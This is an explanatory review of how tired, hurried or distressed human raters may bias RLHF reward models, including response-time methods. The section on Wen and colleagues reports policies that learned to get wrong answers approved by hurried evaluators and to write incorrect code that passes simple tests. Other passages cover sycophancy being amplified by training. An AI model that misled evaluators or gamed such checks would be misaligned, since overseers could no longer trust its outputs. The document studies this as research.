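The evidence is also limited. Only nine people used the tool regularly, and the researchers split their 2,318 suggestions into training and test data at random rather than by person or date. Suggestions from one session could therefore appear in both sets, and the model could score better by recognising the person or the task. The software also recorded a rejection after 30 seconds without activity, so a person who stepped away would be recorded as rejecting a suggestion they hadn't judged.

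Al Awad and colleagues then used the model to hold back suggestions that programmers seemed unlikely to accept. The filter blocked 35% of requests, and acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Filtering alone can't explain the whole rise. Even if people would have rejected every blocked suggestion, the rate would have risen only to about 28% (18.4% / 0.65). Between the two periods, users may also have become more receptive because the tool interrupted them less, or they may have learned to use it better.

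Better evidence that typing can reveal a person's state comes from a study in which researchers knew that state. *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard* examined 14 people affected by sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. A model that used how long they held down each key had AUCs of 93% and 91% in two sessions more than a week apart. It did better than average typing speed or simple statistics on the same key presses. The sample is tiny, and sleep inertia is far stronger than an ordinary afternoon slump. *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* (de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in a normal office, as a proof of principle.

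How long a rater holds down a key should depend less on the item than wording or acceptance does, so it is a more promising sign of the rater's state. But feedback datasets seldom include key timings. Even PRM800K records a time for each item but not for each key. A state that a model can detect will change a learned reward only if it also shifts the labels. Removing the metadata would still leave any signs of state in the text.

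### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers often accept a suggestion before they have decided whether it's any good, but all of these predictors treat acceptance as a judgment of quality. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working with Copilot for up to about 20 minutes. Right afterwards, the programmers watched the recordings and marked what they had been doing at each moment.

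One option was "deferring thought", which meant that the programmers accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to check it later. They marked this 61 times. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's normal colours instead of grey. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and couldn't judge it until the rest had arrived. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they checked first. Mozannar and colleagues warn that deferred checking inflates acceptance rates.

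A quick click can also be a misleading sign of hurry, because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before they finish checking it. For suggestions handled this way, average checking time was about 3 seconds up to acceptance and 15 seconds with later checking included. A careful programmer who accepts code in order to read it properly leaves the same click as a rushed one who never reads it. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict what programmers were doing from Copilot's log, but had too few labeled recordings to do so accurately.

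*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, suggests how many acceptances don't last. It examined a Red Hat and IBM tool that writes code for managing computer systems. The 3,910 people who used the tool on more than one day received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938 of them, or 65.9%. The researchers then tracked what happened to the accepted code.

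| After acceptance | Suggestions | Share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Less than half edited | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Half or more edited | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Less than half edited, but with a different module | 306 | 0.7% |
| Deleted | 7,436 | 18.2% |

A module determines what action the code performs, so Sahoo and colleagues treated a changed module as a rejection. Counting only the first two rows as acceptances lowers the acceptance rate from 65.9% to 49.1%. About a quarter of the original acceptances would therefore become rejections if a developer trained on the stricter label.

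Sahoo and colleagues can't tell why people deleted so much accepted code. Users may have found the grey preview hard to read, as some programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study did, or they may have been trying out different requests. They may also have been tired or in a hurry, but the data contain no specific evidence of either.

The stricter label can also be wrong. It is better evidence than acceptance that someone kept the code, but not necessarily that the suggestion helped. Users changed the module in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of those they only replaced its full name with a shorter one. These count as rejections even though the suggestion was right. Code that someone rewrites heavily may also have been a useful starting point. Ziegler and colleagues found that the share of suggestions people accepted had a correlation of 0.24 with how productive they felt, while the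 share of accepted code that remained unchanged after ten minutes had essentially none.

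## When does rater state change what a reward model learns?

What a reward model learns from a tired or hurried rater depends on how the rater's state changes the scores they implicitly give the two answers. The state might raise both scores, make the rater choose at random, or make one kind of answer more appealing.

### When a state raises both scores

Suppose a cheerful rater likes every answer a little more than usual and adds $c$ to both scores. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between them:

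$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B$$

If gloom lowers a rater's opinion of responses A and B by the same amount, the rater is as likely to choose A as before, so the reward model learns the same thing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant.

With a single rating or acceptance, there is no second answer to cancel the shift. Suppose rested programmers accept a certain kind of code suggestion 20% of the time, and hurry adds 0.5 to the log-odds of acceptance (the natural logarithm of the odds), raising the rate to 29%. Under the illustrative reward in Cursor's post, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the acceptance rate is above 25%. A policy would therefore learn to show this kind of suggestion if it were trained on hurried programmers, but not if it were trained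 on rested ones.

The shift can also affect comparisons that a developer builds from separate ratings. If raters scored answer A in the morning and answer B at the end of a work shift, the two scores contain different values of $c$, and the comparison includes that difference.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this with an experiment in which 2,784 crowd workers checked AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from company reports. Workers chosen at random had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. They corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The experiment changed the task rather than the workers' state, so it doesn't show whether tired people find the same correction more of a burden, though they probably do. The strongest predictor of performance was a trait, scepticism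 of AI, and sceptical workers caught more errors.

### When raters click at random

Let $d$ be the true score difference and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that raters give at random. Random clicks favour A half the time, so

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If $d$ is 2, attentive raters choose A 88% of the time. With 20% random labels, that falls to about 80%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4. The same calculation gives the other values below.

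| True difference | Learned with 20% random labels | Learned with 40% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 |

With enough labels, the reward model still scores the better answer higher. Random clicks shrink large score differences the most, because even a few clicks against an obviously better answer make its advantage look much smaller.

The shrinkage does more harm when it is uneven. Raters might read short prompts carefully but click at random on 40% of long ones. A true reward difference of 2 would then stay at 2 for short prompts but shrink to about 1 for long ones. Policy training would favour good answers less strongly on long prompts, where the policy may need the most improvement.

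In experiments, reward models tolerate a lot of random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The predicted scaling trend still held, with a slightly looser fit, though the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models averaged 80% on a standard benchmark when a quarter of their training labels were random, 72% when three quarters were random, and 53%, close to guessing, when all were random.

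In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, label noise also hurt accuracy more on some kinds of questions than others. Raising the share of random labels from a quarter to half lowered accuracy by less than a point on safety questions, about four points on difficult chat questions and ten on reasoning questions. The reasoning scores moved erratically at higher noise levels, so the exact gaps aren't reliable. Still, noise should do the most harm where the right choice is least obvious.

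Hurried raters may be less sensitive to quality rather than clicking at random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models lower sensitivity by dividing every score difference by a number called the temperature. Doubling the temperature halves every difference, so raters who judged a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. In a simulated grid world, the paper's training method still worked when the temperature rose by 10% but did worse when it doubled.

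Obvious pairs can help distinguish the two kinds of noise. Doubling the temperature or making 37.5% of labels random would cut accuracy from 90% to 75% on a harder pair. On a pair that raters normally get right 99% of the time, accuracy would fall to 81% with random clicking but only to 91% with a doubled temperature. Attention checks are therefore better at catching people who have stopped reading than people who are skimming.

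### When a state favours one kind of answer

More labels won't fix the problem if a state pushes raters in a consistent direction. Hurried raters might favour long answers, for example, or distressed raters reassuring ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this with a simple mixture. Let $p_0$ be the chance that raters in their normal state prefer a reassuring answer, $\delta$ the change in that chance when their state shifts, and $f$ the fraction of labels from raters in the shifted state. Across the whole dataset, the chance is

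$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

Suppose the two answers are otherwise equally good, so $p_0$ is 0.50. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in the shifted state ($f = 0.20$) and those raters prefer the reassuring answer 65% of the time ($\delta = 0.15$), the overall share rises to 0.53. A reward model that fits this share exactly gives the reassuring answer an advantage of

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12.$$

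When the shift is this small, the reward model learns roughly the average of the raters' biases. A preference of 65% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.62 for the reassuring answer, and a fifth of that is 0.12.

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not the bias. With 1,000 independent labels on such pairs, the standard error of the observed share is about 1.6 percentage points. With 100,000 it is about 0.16 points, but the bias is still 3 points. Biases from different states cancel only if their total effects are equal and opposite, for instance if hurried raters shift the share towards long answers about as much as bored raters shift it towards short ones.

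Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. Both $f$ and $\delta$ could be much smaller in real preference data.

Evidence suggests that raters favour some features of answers, such as length, but it doesn't show that a rater's state strengthens this preference. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers raters preferred were systematically longer without a matching gain in safety. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested length more directly with legal documents. The researchers rewrote the lower-quality document in each of 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and annotators judged the pairs again. About 66% of the better document's original advantage was associated with length. The researchers don't call all of this bias, because a good legal answer may need to be long to cover the exceptions.

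That caution applies to rater state too. Raters who favour longer answers late in a session may be skimming, or they may have learned that shorter answers leave things out. Only skimming would move the labels away from their considered judgment.

### How policy training amplifies a small bias

An advantage of 0.12 looks negligible, but policy training can make it matter. The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point has a strength, $\lambda$. At the theoretical optimum, a reward advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

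$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}.$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't set a value for $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. The table assumes that reassuring answers have the same 0.12 advantage throughout and are otherwise no different from the others.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Change in odds | Reassuring answers, starting from 50% | Reassuring answers, starting from 5% |
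|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 times | 53% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 times | 77% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 11 times | 92% | 37% |

Policy training amplifies real differences in quality just as much as it amplifies bias. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an answer that earns 0.5 more reward because it's better gains a factor of about 148 in relative probability. A bias of 0.12 therefore changes which answer wins mainly when the answers are otherwise close. It could still affect a policy's style quite a lot, since the same advice can be worded bluntly or reassuringly.

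The formula describes an ideal policy that real training does not fully reach. The total effect also depends on all the answers the policy might write. Shapira and colleagues analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponential of the reward among the starting policy's answers.

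One consequence is that a style can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose reassuring answers win 60% of the time against nine out of ten alternatives but only 1% of the time against the tenth, perhaps because it contains an urgent warning that the reassuring answers leave out. Overall, they win 54% of comparisons. Their average log-odds, however, are

$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09,$$

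so a Bradley–Terry model that fits these choices gives them a slightly lower average reward. An audit that only counts how often tired raters choose reassuring answers could get the direction of the learned bias wrong.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of questions. They then sampled several answers from a policy and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the rest.

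This is good evidence for the last step, from a biased reward to biased behaviour. It doesn't show that rater state caused the bias, because raters may favour agreement even when fully rested, or they may share the user's mistake.

### Why a thousand raters can count as fifty

Raters at one company may share a schedule, a set of rules and a stream of distressing material, so their states could shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the effect with a standard formula from survey research. If raters work in groups of $n$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the labels within a group are, the effective number of independent raters is

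$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with $\rho = 0.1$, the denominator is 20.9 and the effective number is about 48. This calculation assumes one label per rater. Nobody has directly measured $\rho$ among preference raters.

The average bias is still $f\delta$ when raters aren't independent, but the estimate is less precise. The standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters to about 7 with an effective sample size of 48, so an auditor could easily miss a shift of 3 points.

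Correlation can also make a particular dataset worse than the average suggests, which matters because developers train on the labels they have. If one large group of raters had an unusually bad month, $f$ could be well above its long-run value in that month's data.

### Testing for learned rater state

The cleanest test is to give raters the same pairs when they are rested and when they are tired, at randomly assigned times, and count how many choices change in each direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which did not vary raters' state, people reversed or dropped their preference in 32% of repeated comparisons. A rater who changes a third of their answers when tired might therefore have changed as many when rested.

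Suppose raters judge 100 pairs twice and change their choice on 32 of them. If 16 of the changes switch to the longer answer and 16 to the shorter one, the changes look random. If 24 switch to the longer answer and 8 to the shorter one, raters now choose the longer answer 16 percentage points more often.

A shift is easier to detect in this kind of experiment than in a finished dataset, because comparing rested and tired labels directly measures the full $\delta$ instead of the diluted $f\delta$. By a rough calculation that assumes the repeats are independent, a little over 100 repeated pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point shift, and nearly 3,000 would give the same chance of detecting a 3-point shift.

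*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest existing analysis of real feedback. It reports 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of scored chatbot conversations, where the same person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a scale out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper classifies most of these cases as answers from people who had no real preference to report.

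Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Annotators who rated similar prompts inconsistently gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than more consistent annotators. Excluding the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments rather than symmetric noise.

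Part of that gap may come from how the study measured consistency. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points between similar prompts, so people who give high harm ratings will tend to look consistent. The study didn't measure rater state. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so rater state may explain some of the rest, but so may vague questions. It is still unknown whether leaving out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

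Where nobody has repeated any items, researchers can look for drift within sessions. Let $t$ be the time since the session began, $q$ an answer's quality as judged by unhurried experts, and $x$ its length. A basic model is

$$\text{log-odds of choosing } A = (a + bt)(q_A - q_B) + (g + ht)(x_A - x_B).$$

A negative $b$ means that choices depend less on quality as the session goes on, as random clicking or skimming would produce. If $h$ isn't zero, the raters' preference for length changes. A state that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the choice, so detecting it would take separate ratings or acceptances.

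The analysis has to compare the same prompts and model versions at different points in a session. If a newer model that writes better long answers enters the queue in the afternoon, raters will seem to start preferring longer answers. Changes to the instructions can create a similar false impression. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if the drift disappeared after adjusting for prompt topic, model version and changes to the rating rules. Any remaining drift could still come from practice, so random assignment to long and short sessions gives better evidence.

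Checking only how fast raters work isn't enough, because their standards can change while their speed stays the same. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' Setswana project, agreement fell most sharply after annotators had stopped speeding up. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long seven annotators spent on each of 60 pairs of stories. The fastest annotator typically took under two minutes a pair, against about five for the whole group, but kept a consistent pace. That consistency doesn't show whether the annotator's standards stayed the same.

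Distress needs a slightly different test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways it could affect preference labels. Raters may carry it over from an earlier job, such as labelling violent material, or it may build up while they compare answers about abuse or self-harm. In the first case, labels should depend on earlier assignments, and in the second they should drift as raters see more upsetting prompts. Companies often group prompts by topic, so a rater who has just seen many upsetting prompts is probably looking at another one. Giving all raters the same neutral pairs after upsetting and ordinary batches would separate the effect of distress from the effect of the topic.

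Developers could test whether a change in labels affects the reward model by training one model on labels from rested raters and another on labels from tired raters, using the same pairs. Training several models on each set of labels would show how much models trained on the same labels differ by chance. If tired raters sometimes clicked at random, models trained on their labels should rank answers in mostly the same order, but with smaller score differences. If tired raters favoured reassurance, the models should give a higher score to the more reassuring of two answers that give the same advice.

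People with enough time and rest need to label the answers for this final comparison. Developers usually test a reward model on labels held out from the same collection. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this hides the problem, because a model that has learned the raters' shared bias will predict their biased held-out labels well.

### Five predictions and their rivals

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on sustained distress rather than ordinary tiredness. They think distressed raters will favor answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. They base this on theories of attachment and of how mood affects judgment. They make five predictions, but other explanations could plausibly account for most of the predicted results.

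| Prediction | Another way it could come true |
|---|---|
| Raters favour unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Experience changes their standards, or raters who dislike such answers leave |
| Affected models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral ones | Rested raters also want more comfort in answers to people who are grieving |
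| Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on emotional prompts | Companies choose different tones for these conversations |
| On distressing prompts, affected models validate far more than they redirect the user to advice or help | Developers want the model to listen before it gives advice |
| On borderline prompts, such as ones about suicidal thoughts, affected models refuse less often | Companies have different safety rules |

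Only the first of the five predictions is about raters. It's the most useful, but even with companies' private records, researchers would have to separate the effects of exposure from those of experience and changes in the task.

The other four concern what models write, so outsiders can test them, but they provide little evidence about the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with training that makes a model equally warmer on every kind of prompt. That alternative is too easy to rule out, because almost any sensible developer would want a warmer answer to a bereaved user than to someone asking for a boiling point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that deliberate design, system prompts and later training could all produce similar patterns, and that users may see emotional qualities in a model that aren't there.

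The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. Auditors would collect at least five answers per prompt from each model and measure features such as how soon validation appears and how often it appears relative to practical redirection. They would also need to confirm that software classifies these features much as people do.

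The planned pilot would apply this to three stages of Tülu 3, an open model with a well-documented training process. Comparing stages of one model avoids differences in architecture and early training. However, another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons for the preference-training stage. The pilot could therefore show that preference training changed the model's emotional style, and perhaps that GPT-4o passed on its own style, but it could not show that distressed people caused the change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk fairly describe the pilot as a test of their measuring instrument.

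A causal test would require ratings from the same people under calm and stressful conditions. Such experiments have been suggested, with the caveat that exposing raters to more distressing material needs ethical review. Mild time pressure would be easier to test and is probably more common.

### Policies that persuaded hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to show what happens when a policy learns from people who can't check its work. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes to judge each program.

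| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judges of question answering | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't just making less effort.

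These time limits applied only to the people who tested the models. The training labels came from question-answering judges and Chatbot Arena visitors, who had no time limit. The experiments therefore don't compare a policy trained on hurried labels with one trained on unhurried labels.

The question-answering result also has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that the policy usually received only the beginning of each story. In about 86% to 88% of examples, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the text.

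They reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time with the full stories, a newer model that could take longer texts, and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose without accuracy. When they removed the story information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right, but it doesn't fully explain the original result, despite their claim that it does. They reran only this setup and didn't repeat the tests with people.

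In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. This is very severe time pressure, more like asking raters to judge answers about a book they have never opened, since even a hurried person can look up one quotation.

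The programming experiment is more relevant to hurried raters. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this shortcut, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, even if they failed harder ones. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code was harder to read.

This experiment also had flaws. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models on full correctness instead of the imitated shortcut. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is fairly good evidence that a shortcut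 in the reward can teach a policy to exploit the same shortcut in people, though Wen and colleagues wrote the shortcut into the reward themselves rather than learning it from hurried raters' labels.

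## Does response time measure the preference or the rater's condition?

A rater who picks answer A within seconds may find it obviously better, or may just want to finish the batch. The label is the same either way. Several recent methods use response time to estimate how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer, so they can overestimate the preference of a rater who was only hurrying.

### Why fast choices are often read as strong preferences

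A label gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, which can help a reward model predict preferences between responses nobody has compared. For example, if a rater strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, the rater probably prefers B to C. With many labels for each pair, we could estimate strength from how often raters choose A over B, but in large feedback collections each pair typically gets only one label.

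Response time takes almost no effort to record and could fill the gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people often choose quickly between foods when their preference is strong, and take longer over risky options when they're close to indifferent. People also use response times to guess what others prefer. But people may also take a long time to choose when both options matter a great deal, or delay on purpose when they're bargaining.

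### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model explains why strong preferences should be fast. Picture a marker that starts at zero. While the rater thinks, evidence for A pushes it up, evidence for B pushes it down, and random noise shakes it. The rater chooses A when the marker reaches $+a$ and B when it reaches $-a$. Three quantities determine what happens:

- The drift, $v$, is the marker's average speed towards A. It represents the strength of the preference.
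- The boundary, $a$, is how much evidence the rater wants before deciding. It represents caution.
- Non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the options and clicking.

If the noise has a standard size of 1 and the rater has no initial lean towards either answer, then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

Here $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of $2av$. Labels alone therefore determine only the product of preference and caution.

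Response times supply a second equation. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, so that the average choice is $\tanh(av)$. Dividing this by the mean decision time gives

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{v}{a}.$$

The marker's average position at the moment of decision is its speed multiplied by the average time, $v \times \text{mean time}$. It is also $a \times \text{mean choice}$, because the marker always stops at $+a$ or $-a$. Setting the two equal gives the ratio.

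The model also predicts that, for a given pair and level of caution, a quick label is no more likely to be right than a slow one. Speed helps predict whether a label is right only when we compare different pairs, because raters tend to decide faster on clear pairs.

### How a hurried rater can look twice as sure

Suppose a rater prefers A with $v = 1$ and normally works with $a = 1$. Near the end of a shift, the rater becomes less cautious and $a$ falls to 0.5, but the preference hasn't changed. In the last row of the table, caution stays the same but the drift halves.

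| Rater | Chooses A | Mean decision time | Score difference from labels, $2av$ | Mean choice divided by mean time, $v/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: $v = 1$, $a = 1$ | 88% | 0.76 | 2 | 1 |
| Hurried: $v = 1$, $a = 0.5$ | 73% | 0.23 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower drift: $v = 0.5$, $a = 1$ | 73% | 0.92 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hurried rater is less consistent, but a method that divides choices by response times and assumes a fixed boundary would estimate the preference at twice its actual strength. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would instead halve the score difference. Adding response times can therefore turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

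Response times help separate the last two rows, which produce identical labels. The hurried rater takes 0.23 units of time and the rater with the lower drift takes 0.92. But the drift could be low because the rater is tired and taking in less, or because the two answers are close, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, point out that choices alone identify $av$, that their method identifies $v/a$, and that combining the two gives $v$ and $a$ separately. For the hurried rater, $av$ is 0.5 and $v/a$ is 2. Multiplying them gives $v^2 = 1$, so the preference $v$ is 1, the correct value.

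This correction still works with some mixing of states. If half the labels on the pair come from the careful state and half from the hurried one, and the developer doesn't know which are which, the same calculation gives a preference of about 0.94. But the correction requires enough labels to estimate both quantities, and a measure of decision time that excludes reading time.

### What changes when a rater hurries or tires?

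The example treats hurry as a lower boundary, a natural way to describe someone who settles for less evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Milosavljevic and colleagues, which found that a drift-diffusion model could account for the accuracy and speed of food choices under high and low time pressure. That supports using the model for hurried choices, but it doesn't establish that hurry changes only the boundary.

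Tiredness and sleep loss are harder to assign to a single parameter. Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue, boredom, experience and payment as influences on response time, but do not say which parameter each one affects. A sleepy rater might take in evidence more slowly, which would lower $v$. The same rater might also be impatient to finish, which would lower $a$, or take longer to read, which would raise non-decision time. These changes can offset one another, so a tired rater could take the same time as a rested one. None of the papers on learning methods in this section measures how time pressure or sleep loss changes these quantities in people who compare AI answers.

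Non-decision time is a particular problem in feedback for language models, because reading two long answers can take much longer than choosing between them. The next table adds reading time to the recorded times of the careful and hurried raters from the example, who have the same preference.

| Reading time included | Careful rater's ratio | Hurried rater's ratio | Apparent change in preference |
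|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | Doubles |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.87 | Rises by 21% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | Falls by a third |
| 5 when careful, 2.5 when hurried | 0.13 | 0.17 | Rises by 28% |

A hurried rater's preference looks weaker if reading takes up most of the recorded time and the rater still reads everything, but stronger if the rater skims. A developer therefore can't correct for hurry by assuming that it always inflates the estimate. Combining the two equations doesn't help either. With a reading time of 5, the combined estimate of the careful rater's preference is about 0.36 instead of 1, and the hurried rater's is about 0.21.

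A rater's state could also make them favour one choice before they weigh the evidence. The rising recall threshold in the English mammogram study, for example, looks more like a growing lean towards "clear" than a general loss of caution. In preference data, a rater might lean towards the longer answer before reading either one.

Such a lean affects choices more when the rater is less cautious. Suppose two answers are equally good, so $v = 0$, but the marker starts 0.3 above zero because A is longer. A careful rater with a boundary of 1 chooses A 65% of the time. For a hurried rater with a boundary of 0.5, the marker starts much closer to A's boundary, and the share rises to 80%. The ratio of mean choice to mean time is 0.33 for the careful rater and 3.75 for the hurried one, so a method that ignores the lean would infer a very strong preference from the hurried rater's choices even though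 the answers are equally good.

### What current methods assume about caution

The general framework from 2025 assumes a constant boundary. For each label, it computes

$$\frac{t}{2}g^2 - zg,$$

where $t$ is the response time, $z$ is +1 or −1 for the choice, and $g$ is the model's prediction for that pair. Averaged over many labels, this expression is smallest when $g$ equals mean choice divided by mean time, which is $v/a$ under the drift-diffusion model. The method still works if the rater's initial lean varies from one comparison to the next, provided that the leans average zero. A steady lean towards long answers doesn't meet that condition.

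Echenique and colleagues tested the framework on an experiment in which people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 100 choices for training and 40 for testing, and predicted the wrong choice 6% of the time on average. Fitting each person separately allows a cautious person and a hasty one to have different boundaries, but each person's caution still has to stay constant across the choices. Including response times also made people look more patient than their choices alone suggested. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model also predicted choices better. But the result shows that using response times can change the estimates of what people value, as well as how certain those estimates are.

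*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which many anonymous raters with different preferences may each contribute a single label. The goal is to estimate the average strength of preference across all raters. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices alone can get this average wrong however many labels it has. The paper proves that response times solve the problem if all raters share one boundary, which the method estimates from the data, chiefly from the fastest responses.

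That assumption matters for rater state because caution may vary between annotators or over time, as Echenique and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that when boundaries differ, the estimate converges to the lowest one in the population, so the most hurried raters would determine the boundary estimated for everyone.

By a rough calculation, a careful rater with $v = 1$ and $a = 1$ would then count as if $v$ were about 0.12, because the method assumes much faster answers and gives slow ones almost no weight. A hurried rater with $a = 0.5$ would count in full. Suppose half the raters are careful and prefer A, and the other half are hurried and prefer B equally strongly. The true average preference is zero, but the method would estimate a clear preference for B. This result assumes unlimited data, and smaller samples should give a less extreme one.

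The 2026 paper suggests estimating a separate boundary for each recorded group, such as a type of task or an annotation interface. That would work for rater state if it varied between groups but not within them, for example if one project had a strict timer and another had none. The paper also shows how to remove non-decision time when it is the same for every response. For long answers, it suggests treating reading difficulty as another feature of the pair. These adjustments don't account for a rater who reads the first ten pairs and skims the next ten.

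Its test on real choices used the same experiment on rewards now or later, with 98 people. The researchers measured how closely the estimated preferences matched the direction of the average of 98 separate estimates, with 1 being a perfect match. Their method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 without response times. The improvement is real but small, and the task involved two numbers and a delay rather than two pages of text.

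Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt a model to a new person without retraining. The model predicts the person's next choice from a few of their earlier comparisons. On food choices from 42 people, given 16 earlier comparisons, it predicted 70.5% of new people's choices correctly with response times and 63.1% without them.

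Sun and colleagues fix the boundary at 0.5 for everyone in their theory and explain in a footnote that any other value can be absorbed into the reward. This works for choices, since a Bradley–Terry model estimates only the product of preference and caution. It doesn't work for times in seconds if caution varies, because lowering the boundary reduces the score that choices imply but raises the score that the time ratio implies. In the worked example, their formula would give the careful rater a preference of 0.5 and the hurried one a preference of 1, though both have a true preference of 1. If the examples all came from the end of a tiring session, the model could adapt to the person's hurry as though it were their taste.

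### Ranking times within groups

*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption because it uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those from one rater or one session. It never converts seconds into a strength of preference. When comparisons are grouped by rater, a fast reader's times are never ranked against a slow reader's.

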